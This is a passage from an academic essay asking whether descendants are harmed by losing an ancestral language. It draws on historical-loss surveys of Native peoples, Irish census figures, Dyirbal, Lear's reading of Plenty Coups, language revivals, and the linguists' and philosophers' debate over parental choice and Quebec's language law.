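| Online panel of American Indian adults (Wood and colleagues) | 877 | 12 | Total of 44.40 | 3.7 |

The differences between rows are hard to interpret because the researchers asked about different losses and recruited people in different ways. Wood and colleagues ran their survey during a national election, which may have reminded people of how the government treated their ancestors. Rogers-LaVanne and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to score the scale.

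The score in the Southwest may be low because this community has lost less. About half of the respondents preferred to speak their Native language, alone or along with English. The questionnaire also left out the items on lost land and government relocation because they did not fit the community's history. If that is the reason for the low score, these people seldom thought about losing their language because they still had it, and the result is weak evidence about people who grew up without their Native language.

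### What people think about most

The total score is a poor measure of how much people miss a language, because only one item is about language. Answers to that item averaged 3.0 among Native Hawaiians, 3.2 on the Kenai Peninsula and 3.8 in Southeast Alaska, so the typical respondent thought about the decline of the language between monthly and weekly.

Other losses came to mind more often. In both Alaskan regions, people thought most about the effects of alcoholism, with means of 4.1 and 4.3. In the first sample, almost half of the parents thought about alcoholism at least daily, while a third thought about language loss that often. Native Hawaiians thought most about children's loss of respect for elders, and nearly as often about the destruction of natural resources. People can see all of these things happening around them.

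Respondents thought about the loss of their language more often than about the events that caused it. On the Kenai Peninsula, the item on boarding schools averaged 2.2 and the one on government relocation 2.3, both well below the item on language loss.

### Thoughts, feelings and wishes

People can think often about a loss without missing what was lost. A language teacher might think about the decline of her language every day and be happy in her work, while someone who thinks of it once a year might be very sad about it. Armenta and colleagues acknowledge that the scale does not record how people appraise their thoughts, though they expect frequent thoughts and distress to go together. The companion questionnaire comes closer to measuring regret. Native Hawaiians' answers about sadness and anger averaged about 2.5 on a scale where 2 means "seldom" and 3 means "sometimes". Alaska Native respondents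 averaged about 3.1 for sadness and 2.8 for anger.

Neither questionnaire asks whether people wish they had the language, or what they would give up to get it back. The opening statement tells respondents that their people have suffered losses, so they cannot answer that a particular change was not a loss. Someone who thinks the old spiritual ways were mistaken would have to answer "never", as would someone who misses them but avoids the subject.

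Many respondents may also still speak the language, and the scale's results usually combine them with people who never learned it. Some of the first sample's daily thoughts about language may therefore come from parents who speak it and worry that their children do not. These parents' feelings would be closer to Marie Smith Jones's than to those of Bogon's grandchildren.

There is some evidence that thinking about these losses is bad for people. Armenta and colleagues used the adolescents' answers at each interview to predict their answers at the next. Those who thought more about historical loss tended to become more anxious later, whereas anxiety did not predict later thoughts of loss. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because anxious teenagers brood more about everything, including history. But a third factor, such as discrimination or trouble at home, could lead first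 to thoughts of loss and then to anxiety. The link was also weak. The correlation at any one interview was between 0.22 and 0.24, so one accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in the other.

Whitbeck's 2009 study examined whether the scale was only measuring depression. Depressed people did tend to feel past losses more sharply, but depression and the sense of loss were distinguishable, and most people who were not depressed also thought about the losses. However, Antonio and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Gone and colleagues, which found that studies of historical trauma did not yet give a coherent account of its effects on health.

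### Groups whose regret costs them less

Latinos in the United States have mostly kept their group identity, though many have lost Spanish. In the 2022 survey by Mora and Lopez, 78 percent of Latino adults said a person need not speak Spanish to be considered Latino, but 85 percent thought it at least somewhat important that future generations of Latinos speak it. Among those who spoke little or no Spanish, 54 percent said another Latino had made them feel bad about it.

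These answers show some regret, or at least embarrassment. But people can say that future generations should speak Spanish without committing to learn it themselves. And being teased for poor Spanish does not mean that someone misses it, since they could resent the teasing and still be content with English. These respondents notice their lack of Spanish most around people who speak it. A third-generation Latino with no Spanish-speaking relatives or friends might rarely be reminded of it.

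Ireland is a clearer case of people valuing a language without using it. Most Irish people had ancestors who spoke Irish, schools teach it, and the constitution makes it the first official language. In the 2022 census of the Republic of Ireland, about 1.9 million people, 40 percent of those aged three and over, said they could speak it. Only about 72,000 of them spoke it daily outside the education system, and about 473,000 never spoke it.

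These census numbers don't measure regret, and they can be read in at least two ways. Most Irish people may not miss the language enough to use it, though they have far more help with learning it than most American Indians have with theirs. Or they may want to use it but have nobody to use it with, as in the valley of a hundred families, where each household's choice depended on the others. Each reading is probably true of some people. The sociologist Herbert Gans coined the term symbolic ethnicity in 1979 for pride in a tradition that makes few demands on everyday life, and much of the Irish attachment to Irish fits that description.

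Brittany, in north-western France, shows a similar gap. Surveys have found large majorities in favour of preserving Breton, yet the estimated number of speakers fell from about 207,000 in 2018 to 107,000 in 2024. Most speakers are old, and support among people who do not speak Breton has not produced enough new speakers to replace them.

Descendants in these groups do not seem indifferent, and many will tell a pollster that the language matters. But they live much as they would if it did not, so a survey that measures only approval of a language will overstate how much people miss it.

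### People whom surveys never reach

Every study that used the Historical Loss Scale recruited people who were enrolled in the group or identified with it. Armenta and colleagues recruited children enrolled in a tribe. Antonio and colleagues excluded 21 respondents who did not identify as Hawaiian. Wood and colleagues accepted anyone in an online panel who chose "Native American/American Indian" as a race or ethnicity. This was reasonable for studying indigenous people's health and politics. But the studies cannot show what the average descendant feels, because the descendants least likely to care are also the least likely to identify with the group.

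Many descendants can stop identifying with their ancestors' group. In surveys that the Pew Research Center published in 2017, 97 percent of immigrants from Latin America and Spain identified as Hispanic, but only about half of Americans with Hispanic ancestry did so by the fourth generation or later. If, hypothetically, 80 percent of the half who still identify as Hispanic cared about Spanish and only 10 percent of the other half did, the figure would be 80 percent in a survey of Hispanics but 45 percent among all the descendants.

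Both samples probably also overrepresent people who care about their culture. About 30 percent of the Hawaiian households that received a questionnaire sent one back, and people who never think about Hawaiian culture had little reason beyond a $25 gift card to fill in a long survey. The Alaskan volunteers had joined a study of historical trauma and had strong ties to their culture, scoring 12.8 out of 16 on a measure of cultural identification.

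Most American Indians and Alaska Natives also live away from the places where Whitbeck and others did most of their work. Kennedy, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Social Networks, Cultural Pride, and Historical Loss*, cite a figure of more than 87 percent living outside reservations. They recruited 150 people aged 18 to 25 from this group, through social media, for a programme to prevent substance abuse. Each respondent named up to 15 people they talked to most, and said which of them had discussed the respondent's Native identity with them. The larger the share who had, the more often the respondent thought about historical loss. After accounting for these social networks, being born on a reservation or speaking a tribal language at home made no difference to how often respondents thought about it.

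People can also return to a group. Magarati and colleagues cite census figures showing that the number of Americans who reported being American Indian or Alaska Native alone grew by 27 percent between 2010 and 2020, while the number who reported it along with another race grew by 160 percent. Births cannot explain growth that fast. Changes to the census form explain part of it, but many people must also have reported an ancestry they had not reported before. Someone who learns at forty that her great-grandmother spoke Ojibwe may start to regret the loss of a language she had never thought about.

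Most of the languages that Ethnologue counts as extinct have no survey of their speakers' descendants. There is no tribal roll to sample from, and many descendants would not know they descend from speakers. Connell could list Bogon's grandchildren because he arrived while Bogon was alive. A researcher arriving a century later would have no obvious way to tell that family's descendants from other speakers of Mvop.

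### When a loss is felt

The strongest pattern in this evidence is that people feel a loss when they still identify with the group that suffered it. Ehlers and colleagues (2013) surveyed 306 adults on eight reservations in southern California and found that those who identified more strongly with an American Indian way of life thought about historical losses more often. Kennedy and colleagues found that discussing Native identity was associated with both cultural pride and thoughts of loss. People who do not think of a language as their own have no particular reason to notice that it is gone.

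Identity by itself does not seem to make the loss painful. In the California survey, people who identified strongly with the Indian way of life thought about the losses more but did not report more distress over them. People with incomes under $20,000 and unmarried people reported both more thoughts and more distress. In Alaska, stronger cultural identification went with better general wellbeing. Continuing disadvantage may therefore turn awareness of loss into distress. These are correlations in small samples, and poverty makes many other things distressing too, but the pattern would help explain why the Irish can value their language without regularly grieving over it. Ireland is now independent and fairly rich, and people there are not reminded of the loss by worse housing or shorter lives.

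The evidence about remembered coercion is less clear. Respondents in Alaska thought about boarding schools less often than about language, so memories of coercion cannot be the only reason people think about the loss. Coercion may matter more for how people describe what happened. When Native Hawaiian community leaders revised the scale, they changed "the loss of our land" to "the taking of our land". Few people would describe a family's move from Spanish to English in suburban Los Angeles as a taking, though some of those families had children in schools that punished them for speaking Spanish. A good test, which none of these studies ran, would ask the same questions of descendants of people who were forced to give up a language and descendants of people who chose to, with similar incomes in both groups.

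Regret can also last a long time. Ehlers and colleagues found that respondents under 30 thought about historical losses as often as older ones did, and concluded that such thoughts were not fading. The passage of time alone evidently does not make people stop feeling a loss, at least on reservations where people still share an identity and many are poor.

The second step of the argument about unfelt loss is therefore false of many indigenous peoples and only partly true of Latinos and the Irish. It is most likely to be true where the group has merged into its neighbours, as may have happened to Bogon's family. That is a prediction, since nobody has surveyed people like them.

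## Why a loss can go unnoticed by those born after it

A person may not miss an ancestral language because another one serves just as well, or because her parents never told her it existed. In either case she would tell a surveyor that she has no regrets, but only in the first case can we learn much from her answer about whether the loss matters. So it helps to know why she has no regrets.

### Nothing to compare it with

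People can't easily miss a way of life they have never seen. Speakers of Dyirbal, a group of dialects from the rainforest of north Queensland in Australia, once used a second vocabulary near certain relatives, such as a mother-in-law. It had the same sounds and grammar as everyday speech but different words. Wohlgemuth, in *Dyirbal in assimilation*, a seminar paper based on work by the linguists R. M. W. Dixon and Annette Schmidt, reports that it fell out of use in the 1930s. When Schmidt studied young people in one Dyirbal community in 1982, the oldest were about 35, so none of them had grown up hearing it. An elder could have told them about the custom, but only as something from the past, and their own lives would not have seemed incomplete without it.

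People can regret the lack of something they never had. A child who never met her grandmother may still miss having one, because her friends have grandmothers. Third-generation Latinos are in a similar position when they meet relatives who speak Spanish. Bogon's grandchildren had no such comparison after he died, because nobody around them spoke Kasabe.

### A replacement that does the same work

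As their Dyirbal weakened, the young people Schmidt studied filled the gaps with English. Traditional Dyirbal shows where something is by adding an ending to the noun, but two of Schmidt's speakers always used English prepositions instead, and the others sometimes did. One sentence she recorded, about a woman sitting on a log, has an English "on" in the middle of Dyirbal words. Most of the speakers had also stopped using a special verb form for two actions by the same person and instead joined the verbs with English words for "and" or "then". Someone who replaces a language piece by piece like this may never find herself unable to say what she wants.

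The replacement also has fewer needs to meet if people's lives have changed. According to Senft's introduction to work on endangered languages, a community that stops using its language to talk about plants, animals and land loses the knowledge that went with that talk, and often the way of life that depended on it. People who now buy their food with wages won't notice that they lack the words for finding it in a forest.

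An art can also be lost without descendants noticing. The Greek historian Diodorus Siculus described the Gauls as terse talkers who often spoke in riddles. In a 2001 essay, the Foundation for Endangered Languages argues that the Gauls' techniques of rhetoric never passed into Latin and were lost with the Gaulish language. Their descendants had Latin rhetoric instead, so they could admire a good speech without suspecting that their ancestors had a different kind of rhetoric, whose quality nobody can now judge.

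Descendants may also feel no regret because the replacement serves them well, which is the most innocent explanation. If English does everything a young Dyirbal woman wants from a language, her contentment may be reasonable. It would be less reasonable if she had wanted things that only Dyirbal could give her, such as an easy conversation with her grandmother, and had never found out that it could.

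### Speakers notice late too

The last speakers often don't notice the loss until their children have already stopped learning the language. Dixon wrote in 1997 that "a community does not realise its language is threatened until it is too late", as quoted in Newman's *The Endangered Languages Issue as a Hopeless Cause*.

When Dixon began work on Dyirbal in 1963, it had several score fluent speakers, including a fair number of children, and seemed to him reasonably healthy. *A changing language situation* (Dixon 1991) reports that the younger people switched to English over the next quarter-century. By 1993 only about six people could speak Dyirbal, all over about 65. If a trained linguist could misjudge the language's health, its speakers could too. A similar shift happened in the Alaskan village of Chevak, where almost everyone spoke the local Eskimo language in 1978 and no schoolchildren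 did by 1996.

The change is hard to see because adults go on talking to one another as before. A mother who answers her son in English notices only that conversation, and it takes a census or a long absence to see that every household is doing the same. *A World of Many (Fewer) Voices* records that Marta Kongarayeva, a speaker of the Siberian language Tofa who knew that few of her people were left, told a visiting linguist that he had "come too late to learn our language".

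Dixon's rule is probably too strong. He drew it from cases where languages were dying, which leaves out communities that noticed in time and kept their language. In New Zealand, for example, Māori parents and elders started preschools in the early 1980s in which the staff spoke only Māori, while many older people still spoke it fluently. But where the rule holds, children lose both the language and any story of its loss, because their parents did not notice the loss as it happened.

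### Parents who do not speak of it

Other parents know what they have lost but don't talk about it, and the Dyirbal had reason not to. Disease and shootings cut the Aboriginal population of their region to perhaps a tenth of its former size within 50 years of the first white settlement. In 1982 many employers still penalised workers for speaking Dyirbal, and the school taught only in English. Parents often spoke English at home to avoid adding to the disadvantages their children already faced.

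The children learned this low opinion of Dyirbal along with English. Twelve of the 20 or so young speakers in the community agreed to take part in Schmidt's study, but they tried to send her to older people because they thought their own Dyirbal wasn't worth a linguist's attention. When they felt she was watching them, they switched to English or to a stiff, more correct Dyirbal. Someone embarrassed by her language is more likely to hide it than to mourn its loss, and her children may hear little about it.

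After decades in which the state pressed the Sami to become Norwegian, many Sami on Norway's northern coast stopped telling outsiders, and then their own children, that they were Sami. The 1930 census recorded many Sami in districts where the 1950 census recorded hardly any. Some of the grandchildren found out only as adults, and a number of them then took up the language or Sami politics. Until then, they had felt no loss because they didn't know there was one, not because they were indifferent.

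Silence like this can make a forced loss look voluntary within two generations. People whose grandparents were beaten by teachers for speaking their language may sincerely say that their family just preferred Norwegian or English.

### When the concepts go with the practice

In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear describes a loss that people cannot state. He starts from a remark by Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow, a people of the American plains who lived by hunting buffalo and fighting their neighbours. In the late 1920s Plenty Coups told his life story to a white writer, Frank Linderman. He talked readily about war and horse-stealing but would not talk about the years after the Crow moved onto their reservation in the 1880s. When the buffalo went away, he said, his people's hearts fell to the ground, and "After this nothing happened."

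Much did happen to him. According to an essay in The Point, he married, moved to the reservation and testified several times before Congress. Time's review of Linderman's book reported that he urged young Crow men to enlist when the United States entered the First World War, and that the government chose him to lay the Indian wreath on the grave of the Unknown Soldier.

Lear asks what would have to be the case for Plenty Coups's words to be true. As Chokr explains in his review of *Radical Hope*, Lear rejects two natural readings: that Plenty Coups was depressed, and that he was using a figure of speech for the end of an era. The first treats a statement about the world as a symptom, and the second avoids asking whether the statement was true.

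Lear's answer depends on counting coups. A Crow warrior gained honour by striking an armed enemy with a stick, or by planting a stick in the ground and refusing to retreat behind it. War and hunting also gave meaning to the rest of Crow life, from children's names to the content of prayers. Once the government had ended warfare between tribes, a man could still wave a stick, but nothing he did could count as a coup. In Lear's analogy, a person might be unable to order a buffalo burger because the restaurant has run out of buffalo, or because restaurants no longer exist and nothing anyone says can count as an order. The Crow were in the second position, so Lear argues that they had lost the concepts they would have needed to tell their own story. He calls this "the real loss of a point of view", a passage the philosopher Charles Taylor quotes in The New York Review of Books.

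This reading depends heavily on four English words. Linderman worked through an interpreter, although he checked the translation by sign language, according to the Montana Historical Society. Plenty Coups also went on to say that Linderman knew that part of the story himself and had seen "what happened to us" when the buffalo went. Linderman had lived in Montana since 1885, so Plenty Coups may simply have seen no point in describing it to him. Lear told an interviewer for Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective* that he does not know what Plenty Coups meant and had only tried to work out what he might have meant.

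Whatever he meant, Plenty Coups felt the loss. So did Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman who told Linderman, "I am trying to live a life that I do not understand." Both had known the old life, and if Lear is right, they were grieving for something they could no longer put into words. The loss could go unfelt later, among people who know of counting coups only as a historian does. They might be sorry that it ended, but they would not feel what a warrior felt when he had nowhere left to plant his coup stick.

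Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, objects that Lear confuses a way of life that has become impossible with one that no longer makes sense. Someone whose beloved has died can still long for her, but someone who has fallen out of love can't see what he ever saw in her and would be embarrassed to have her back. Dreyfus says people could be nostalgic for buffalo burgers in both of Lear's restaurant cases, so both are cases of impossibility. The old life would stop making sense only if the burger lover became a vegetarian who found the idea of eating them disgusting.

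Lear replied in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009) that people easily overlook a breakdown in practical intelligibility because they tend to treat it as a theoretical problem. An old chief could explain what counting coups had been and still be unable to use the idea in deciding what to do tomorrow. This seems a fair defence of Lear's account of Plenty Coups, but Dreyfus's distinction is still useful for understanding descendants. A Crow woman today might feel no longing for the warrior's life because she cannot imagine it from the inside, or because she imagines it very well and objects to scalping people. If she objects, her lack of regret is a considered judgment, and her having been born too late does not discredit it.

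The Crow are a poor example of descendants who feel nothing. When Lear spoke at the tribal college, elders who did not know whether the Crow would still exist in 50 years asked him how the Jews had survived as a people. The Crow have also revived the concept of a coup. Nina Sanders, a Crow curator, struggled for a year to put on an exhibition of Crow art at the Field Museum in Chicago. At the celebration, a tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today." Lear agreed, although Plenty Coups could not have imagined such a coup. The Crow could revive the idea because they still had the phrase and a community that cared about it.

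The Maya word *pitz* once named the sacred ball game in which the Divine Twins escaped from the Lords of Death. The word survives in many Mayan languages, and children use it for games with balls made of grass. Its ritual meaning seems to have been lost, and the children who use the word now have no reason to suspect that it ever meant more.

### People who relearned a language

If ignorance and silence keep descendants content, some of them should feel differently once they learn the language. People who have regained a dormant language are the best available test of this.

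The Wampanoag language of Massachusetts had had no speakers for well over a century when Jessie Little Doe Baird, a member of the tribe, began reconstructing it in the 1990s. She has said that she started after repeated dreams in which people spoke to her in words she did not recognise. She worked from old documents, including a seventeenth-century Bible, and raised a daughter who spoke Wampanoag from birth. The last fluent speaker of Warrungu, in Queensland, died in 1981, after teaching what he knew to the linguist Tasaku Tsunoda. *Language Endangerment and Language Revitalization* (Tsunoda, 2016) describes how, about twenty years later, the speaker's granddaughter and two great-granddaughters were taking lessons from Tsunoda. These cases show that people can want a language again after a long gap, but not how often they do.

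For a 2019 study, Leda Sivak and her colleagues interviewed a small group of people taking part in the revival of Barngarla, a South Australian language that had been dormant since about 1960. The participants connected the revival with their wellbeing and with stronger ties to family, ancestors and land. In New Zealand, the linguist Jeanette King interviewed about thirty adults who had become fluent in Māori as a second language. They often described learning it as a journey that had changed who they were. Unlike the Barngarla learners, they could learn from native speakers, because Māori never became dormant.

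At Miami University in Ohio, students from the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma take courses on the history and language of their people, the Myaamia. The last speakers of the language had died by the 1960s, and Daryl Baldwin, a tribal member, revived it from written records. Researchers at the university reported that students identified more strongly with the tribe as they took the courses, and that more of the tribe's students graduated than before the courses began in 2003. Few of these students become fluent, and the friends or mentors they gained from the tribe through the courses could explain these results.

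These findings count against the idea that descendants' contentment is always well informed. Someone who says that a language changed who she was implies that she had been missing something before. But the interviewers met only people who had already chosen to learn, which seriously limits what the interviews show about other descendants. Suppose 5 percent of a people's descendants relearn its language and nine in ten of them are very glad they did. The share of all descendants who would be glad could then be anywhere from 4.5 percent, if nobody else would enjoy it, to 99.5 percent, if everybody else would. The interviews cannot narrow this range because they include no one from the other 95 percent.

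People also tend to value what they have worked hard for, and learning a language from old documents is very hard work. A learner may also come to remember a vague sense of something missing that she did not have before she started. Researchers could deal with much of this by interviewing people before they begin. Where a course has more applicants than places, they could also admit people by lottery and compare them with those who were not admitted. The result would still apply only to people who wanted to learn.

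Ireland avoids the problem of self-selection, since schools there teach Irish to nearly every child. Most people who learned it that way seldom use it, which suggests that many descendants would not find a regained language life-changing. But few pupils leave school fluent, so most never find out what it is like to live in Irish. The adults King interviewed got much further, but they had chosen to learn. Nobody seems to have studied a group that was both unselected and fluent.

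### What silence can show

People's lack of regret is evidence that they lost nothing valuable only to the extent that they would have regretted a real loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a man whose parents hid their language from him has a 98 percent chance of reporting no regret if the language would have added nothing to his life, and a 95 percent chance if it would have added a great deal. Someone who started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that he lost nothing at 51 percent, so his answer is almost no evidence either way. Asking a thousand people like him would not help much, because their parents' silence shaped all their answers in the same way.

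A woman who grew up with both languages and has lived in both communities might say that she does not miss the old language. Suppose the chance of that answer is 90 percent if she lost nothing of value and 40 percent if she lost a lot. From the same starting point, the probability that she lost nothing of value rises to 69 percent. Her answer is still far from proof, but it is useful evidence because she could have noticed the difference.

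The people who know both ways of life are mostly the last speakers and the bilingual parents, and they don't agree. In 1991 a man in rural Kenya who spoke Dahalo, a language with a few hundred speakers, proudly told the linguist Peter Ladefoged that his sons spoke only Swahili. His lack of regret is better evidence than his sons' would be because he knew the language, though he had never lived without it. He had also lived for years among people who looked down on small languages, which may have influenced him as it influenced the young Dyirbal speakers. The last fluent speaker of Warrungu, by contrast, told Tsunoda that the language would die with him and that Tsunoda should write everything down properly.

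Descendants may not notice a loss, so their silence does not rule one out, but it does not show that one occurred either. To decide whether they are worse off, someone has to look at what disappeared and what replaced it.

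## The case that no one is harmed

Some linguists have compared what disappeared with what replaced it and concluded that descendants are no worse off, and are often better off. Others defend only part of this view, such as the right of parents to choose their children's language. Their claims combine into a strong argument, though probably no single writer has defended all of it:

1. Descendants grow up with a complete language.
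2. It gives them work, the freedom to move and a larger community.
3. Their parents chose it for them, as parents may.
4. Nobody is owed one particular language.
5. An outcome wrongs nobody if nobody who lives with it complains.

The claims about a complete language and its advantages are about harm, while the others are about whether anyone has wronged the descendants. A surgeon who operates on a man against his will wrongs him even if she cures him, and a shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop is harmed without being wronged.

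### A complete language and a larger community

Linguists generally hold that no language is better than another. *On Language Endangerment, once more* (2015), a post on the linguistics blog Humans Who Read Grammars, recommends telling this to communities that have learned to look down on their own language. The principle also supports the case that no one is harmed. If Swahili is as good as any other language, a child who grows up speaking it instead of their ancestors' language lacks nothing that a language normally provides. The philosopher Ethan Nowak disagrees, for reasons given in *Harm to last speakers, ancestors and the group, and loss without a victim*.

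The linguist John McWhorter argues that languages differ mostly by accident. One of his examples is the Latin *augustus*, which became *agosto* in Spain and *août* in France, a difference with no cultural significance. According to *Don't Cry for Eyak*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his 2009 essay, he thinks it romantic to believe that each language carries its own view of the world. He points out that Native American groups would bristle at being told they were no longer Indian because they spoke English.

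The linguist David Harrison, on a Swarthmore College page, compares people who call linguistic differences random drift to someone who says the Pyramid of Cheops differs from Notre Dame only because stone-cutting evolved differently in the two places. This is a good reply to the idea that whatever began by chance must be trivial. But the epics and myths Harrison wants to protect are things people made with a language, and descendants can have some of them in translation.

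The measured effects of language on thought are mostly small. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2026), in *Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them*, describes an experiment on Russian, which has separate words for light and dark blue. Experimenters showed people one blue square above two others and asked which of the lower two matched it. Russian speakers answered 124 milliseconds faster on average when the wrong square fell under the other Russian word for blue, and English speakers showed no such effect. It is hard to believe that being an eighth of a second slower at this task makes anyone's life worse. Davis also cites studies in which learning an ancestral language was associated with less suicide, unemployment and isolation in disadvantaged communities. If learning the language caused these benefits, losing it would be a serious loss, but he notes that people who are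 already doing better may be more eager to learn.

McWhorter also sees gains. He calls language death "a symptom of people coming together", which brings economic opportunity and the exchange of ideas. In *The Ecology of Language*, the linguist Salikoko Mufwene (1998) complained that his colleagues had shown little interest in how language shift harms and benefits the speakers themselves, and had written more about lost heritage than about what people hoped to gain.

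Two island communities on the American coast support McWhorter's point. In *Language Endangerment*, Mufwene describes how richer white people moved in near both communities, each of which had a stigmatised way of speaking. The islanders of Ocracoke, North Carolina, were also white. They mixed and intermarried with the newcomers, and their dialect is now endangered. On the Sea Islands of South Carolina and Georgia, the newcomers lived apart from the black islanders, who still speak Gullah. Gullah and the Ocracoke dialect may both count as kinds of English, but the decline of the Ocracoke dialect resembles language shift. More segregation might have preserved the dialect, but few people would say the islanders should have been more segregated.

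McWhorter goes too far in claiming that indigenous languages survive only in isolated communities that mistreat women and lack modern medicine. Welsh, for example, survives in a country with a national health service. Mufwene himself describes African city-dwellers who use a widely shared African language at work and in the street but do not always give up their parents' language.

Children can also be bilingual, which weakens the argument from work and mobility. Jobs and schooling are reasons for a boy in rural Kenya to learn Swahili, but they do not show that he is better off speaking only Swahili than speaking both Swahili and his parents' language.

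Mufwene's answer is that people often could not keep both. Mufwene (2016), in *A cost-and-benefit approach to language loss*, writes that many who shift intend to stay bilingual but have fewer and fewer occasions to use the old language. Whether their descendants are worse off then depends on how many other families we imagine acting differently. If only Bogon's family had kept Kasabe, his grandchildren would have had a second language and almost nobody to speak it with. If every Kasabe family had kept it, they could have had a whole village's jokes and stories in Kasabe as well as their life in Mvop. They might well be worse off than in that second case, although no single household could have brought it about. (This assumes that the same grandchildren would have existed, a difficulty known as the non-identity problem, which *Whether descendants can be harmed by a loss they do not feel*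 takes up.)

### What parents may decide

In 1992 the journal *Language* published papers in which Ken Hale, Michael Krauss and five other linguists urged their profession to respond to language loss. In *Another view of endangered languages*, Ladefoged (1992) praised their work but said many responsible linguists held contrary views.

Ladefoged's best-known example is a Dahalo speaker whose teenage sons could still understand the language but spoke only Swahili. The man smiled as he told Ladefoged this, and he had no regrets. He was proud that his sons had been to school and knew things that he did not. Ladefoged asked what right he had to say that the man was wrong.

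That is a fair question for a visiting linguist to ask himself, but it concerns his own authority, not how the sons' lives will go. A doctor must accept a competent patient's refusal of treatment but may still think it a mistake. Similarly, the Humans Who Read Grammars post argues that a language is its users' "to lose or to hold" and that linguists must not overrule them, yet it calls the loss bad.

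The case for parental choice is stronger when it rests on necessity. Parents have to choose a language for their child, since they cannot ask a newborn which it would like or raise it without one. They also choose its religion, its neighbourhood and sometimes its country, and most people accept this if the child gets a decent upbringing. Raising a child in Swahili easily meets that standard. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, meaning that parents should not close off too many of the choices their children could make as adults. His principle favours raising a child in both languages where possible, and probably favours the larger language where it is not.

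Nancy Dorian, who had studied the Gaelic speakers of Sutherland, replied to Ladefoged in 1993 that later generations may come to regret the decision to give up a language. The father's pride is weak evidence of what his grandchildren will think once schooling is ordinary and Dahalo is rare. But we cannot expect parents to give up a real advantage for their children because a grandchild might one day regret losing the language.

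Ladefoged also had a political argument. Tanzania was striving for unity, its leaders saw tribalism as a threat, and the spread of Swahili was a major force against it, so he thought it irresponsible to do anything that might seem to help preserve tribalism. This argument is about what is good for the country, and people can accept it and still think that speakers of small languages lose something. It also shows only that Tanzanians should learn Swahili, since people who speak Sukuma at home can be loyal to Tanzania. According to *Africa's Endangered Languages* (2017), the most immediate threats to minority languages in Africa usually come from other local or regional languages, and Swahili in Tanzania is one of the exceptions. Linguists had helped create the policies Ladefoged defended. Mufwene recalls that in the 1960s they advised developing countries to promote national languages for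 the sake of unity.

Even if every parent acted reasonably, the result could be unjust. In her doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Language Loss and Injustice*, Song (2022) imagines three mountains, each with its own people and language. People on the poorest mountain keep moving to the richer ones in search of a better life, until their language is close to extinction. No one in the story is cruel. Song argues that when people habitually rank some languages above others, their ordinary, innocent choices can create a hierarchy that does serious harm, which she calls a structural injustice. If she is right, defending the Dahalo father does not justify the conditions in which he had to choose.

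### Whether anyone is owed a particular language

Mufwene distinguishes a person's mother tongue from their heritage language, the one their ancestors spoke. The Dahalo man's sons probably had Swahili as their mother tongue and Dahalo as their heritage language. Mufwene asks whether people are supposed to be tied to an ancestral culture the way society ties them to a race or ethnicity. If they are not, it is hard to see why the sons have a claim to Dahalo that a neighbour's sons lack.

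Nobody speaks the languages of most of their ancestors. Davis observes that Chaucer's English differs from modern English as much as many endangered languages differ from their nearest living relatives, and asks whether we should weep for it. Modern English speakers do not seem to have been wronged by losing Middle English. However, English changed slowly enough that grandparents and grandchildren could always talk to each other. When a community switches to another language, grandparents and grandchildren can be left without a common language within sixty years, and a child may have a stronger claim to talk with her grandmother than to speak Middle English.

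In "Why Regret Language Death?" (2001), Neil Levy gives a reason to care about languages that does not depend on how well they serve their speakers. Davis quotes him as saying that nobody has strong feelings about preserving invented languages, and that we therefore value languages only as "the product of a certain kind of history". Davis doubts this. Esperanto is about 140 years old and has native speakers, a literature and a culture. But Esperanto may help Levy's case, since it now has a history of its own. On his view, Swahili could do everything Dahalo does without replacing what made Dahalo valuable, just as a perfect copy of an old letter does not replace the letter. That would explain why someone might regret the death of a language. It would not show that the sons were owed the language, because people are not generally owed valuable old things.

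One could also argue that the state should keep a language alive to protect people's self-esteem, since they often take pride in their language's standing and its decline can make them think less of themselves. The political philosopher Alan Patten doubts, with good reason, that lost self-esteem can justify this. A member of a shrinking church may also feel diminished, but the state does not owe her a full congregation. The argument also protects only people who identify with the language. Descendants who think of themselves simply as Swahili speakers have no pride in Dahalo to lose, so the argument gives the state no reason to act for their sake.

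Song's theory has a similar limit. She argues that people have an interest in being able to go on speaking their own language. That argument is strong for Marie Smith Jones, who had nobody left to speak Eyak with. For someone who grew up speaking English, though, this interest protects English.

### Laws meant to keep a language alive

Malik (2011), in *romancing the tongue*, objects to treating the preservation of languages as a moral good "even when no one wishes to speak them". He quotes David Crystal's argument that we should care about dying languages for the same reason we care about dying species, because both losses reduce the planet's diversity. The comparison with species also came up in a dispute between the philosophers Charles Taylor and Jürgen Habermas over French in Quebec.

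Quebec's 1977 language law required most children in publicly funded schools, including those of French-speaking parents and immigrants, to attend French-language ones. Taylor defended the aim of such laws in "The Politics of Recognition" (1992). Quebec could have served its current French speakers by offering them services in French and letting the next generation do as it liked, but it also wanted to ensure that a community of people who identified as French speakers would exist in the future. Taylor thought a liberal society could adopt such a goal if it protected everyone's fundamental rights and respected those who did not share it.

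Habermas replied that a cultural tradition, unlike a species, lasts because it convinces the people who grow up in it, and they take it over, criticise it and change it. The state can give them the chance to do this, but it cannot guarantee that they will, because a guarantee would take away their freedom to reject it.

On Habermas's view the Dahalo man's sons must be free to give up Dahalo. But they must also have been free to keep it, and a boy who never learned it as a child may need years to learn it later. Someone who grows up with two languages can drop one with little effort. Habermas's principle therefore seems to support teaching a small language well to its speakers' children, though not forbidding them other languages. Quebec's law falls between these two policies. It limits parents' choice of school, but pupils in French schools also learn English and can live in English as adults.

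The law also deals with a problem that Habermas's account of free acceptance leaves out. In the valley of a hundred families, no household could save the language alone, but a rule binding all of them could. This justifies the rule only if most of the families want the language to survive, so it would not justify imposing the rule on families like the Dahalo man's if most of them were glad to change.

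Descendants' contentment cannot settle this dispute, because they would probably be content under either policy. Children will mostly be happy with the language they are raised in, whether Quebec requires French or lets their parents choose English. If their satisfaction showed that choosing English harmed no one, it would also show that the law preventing that choice harmed no one.

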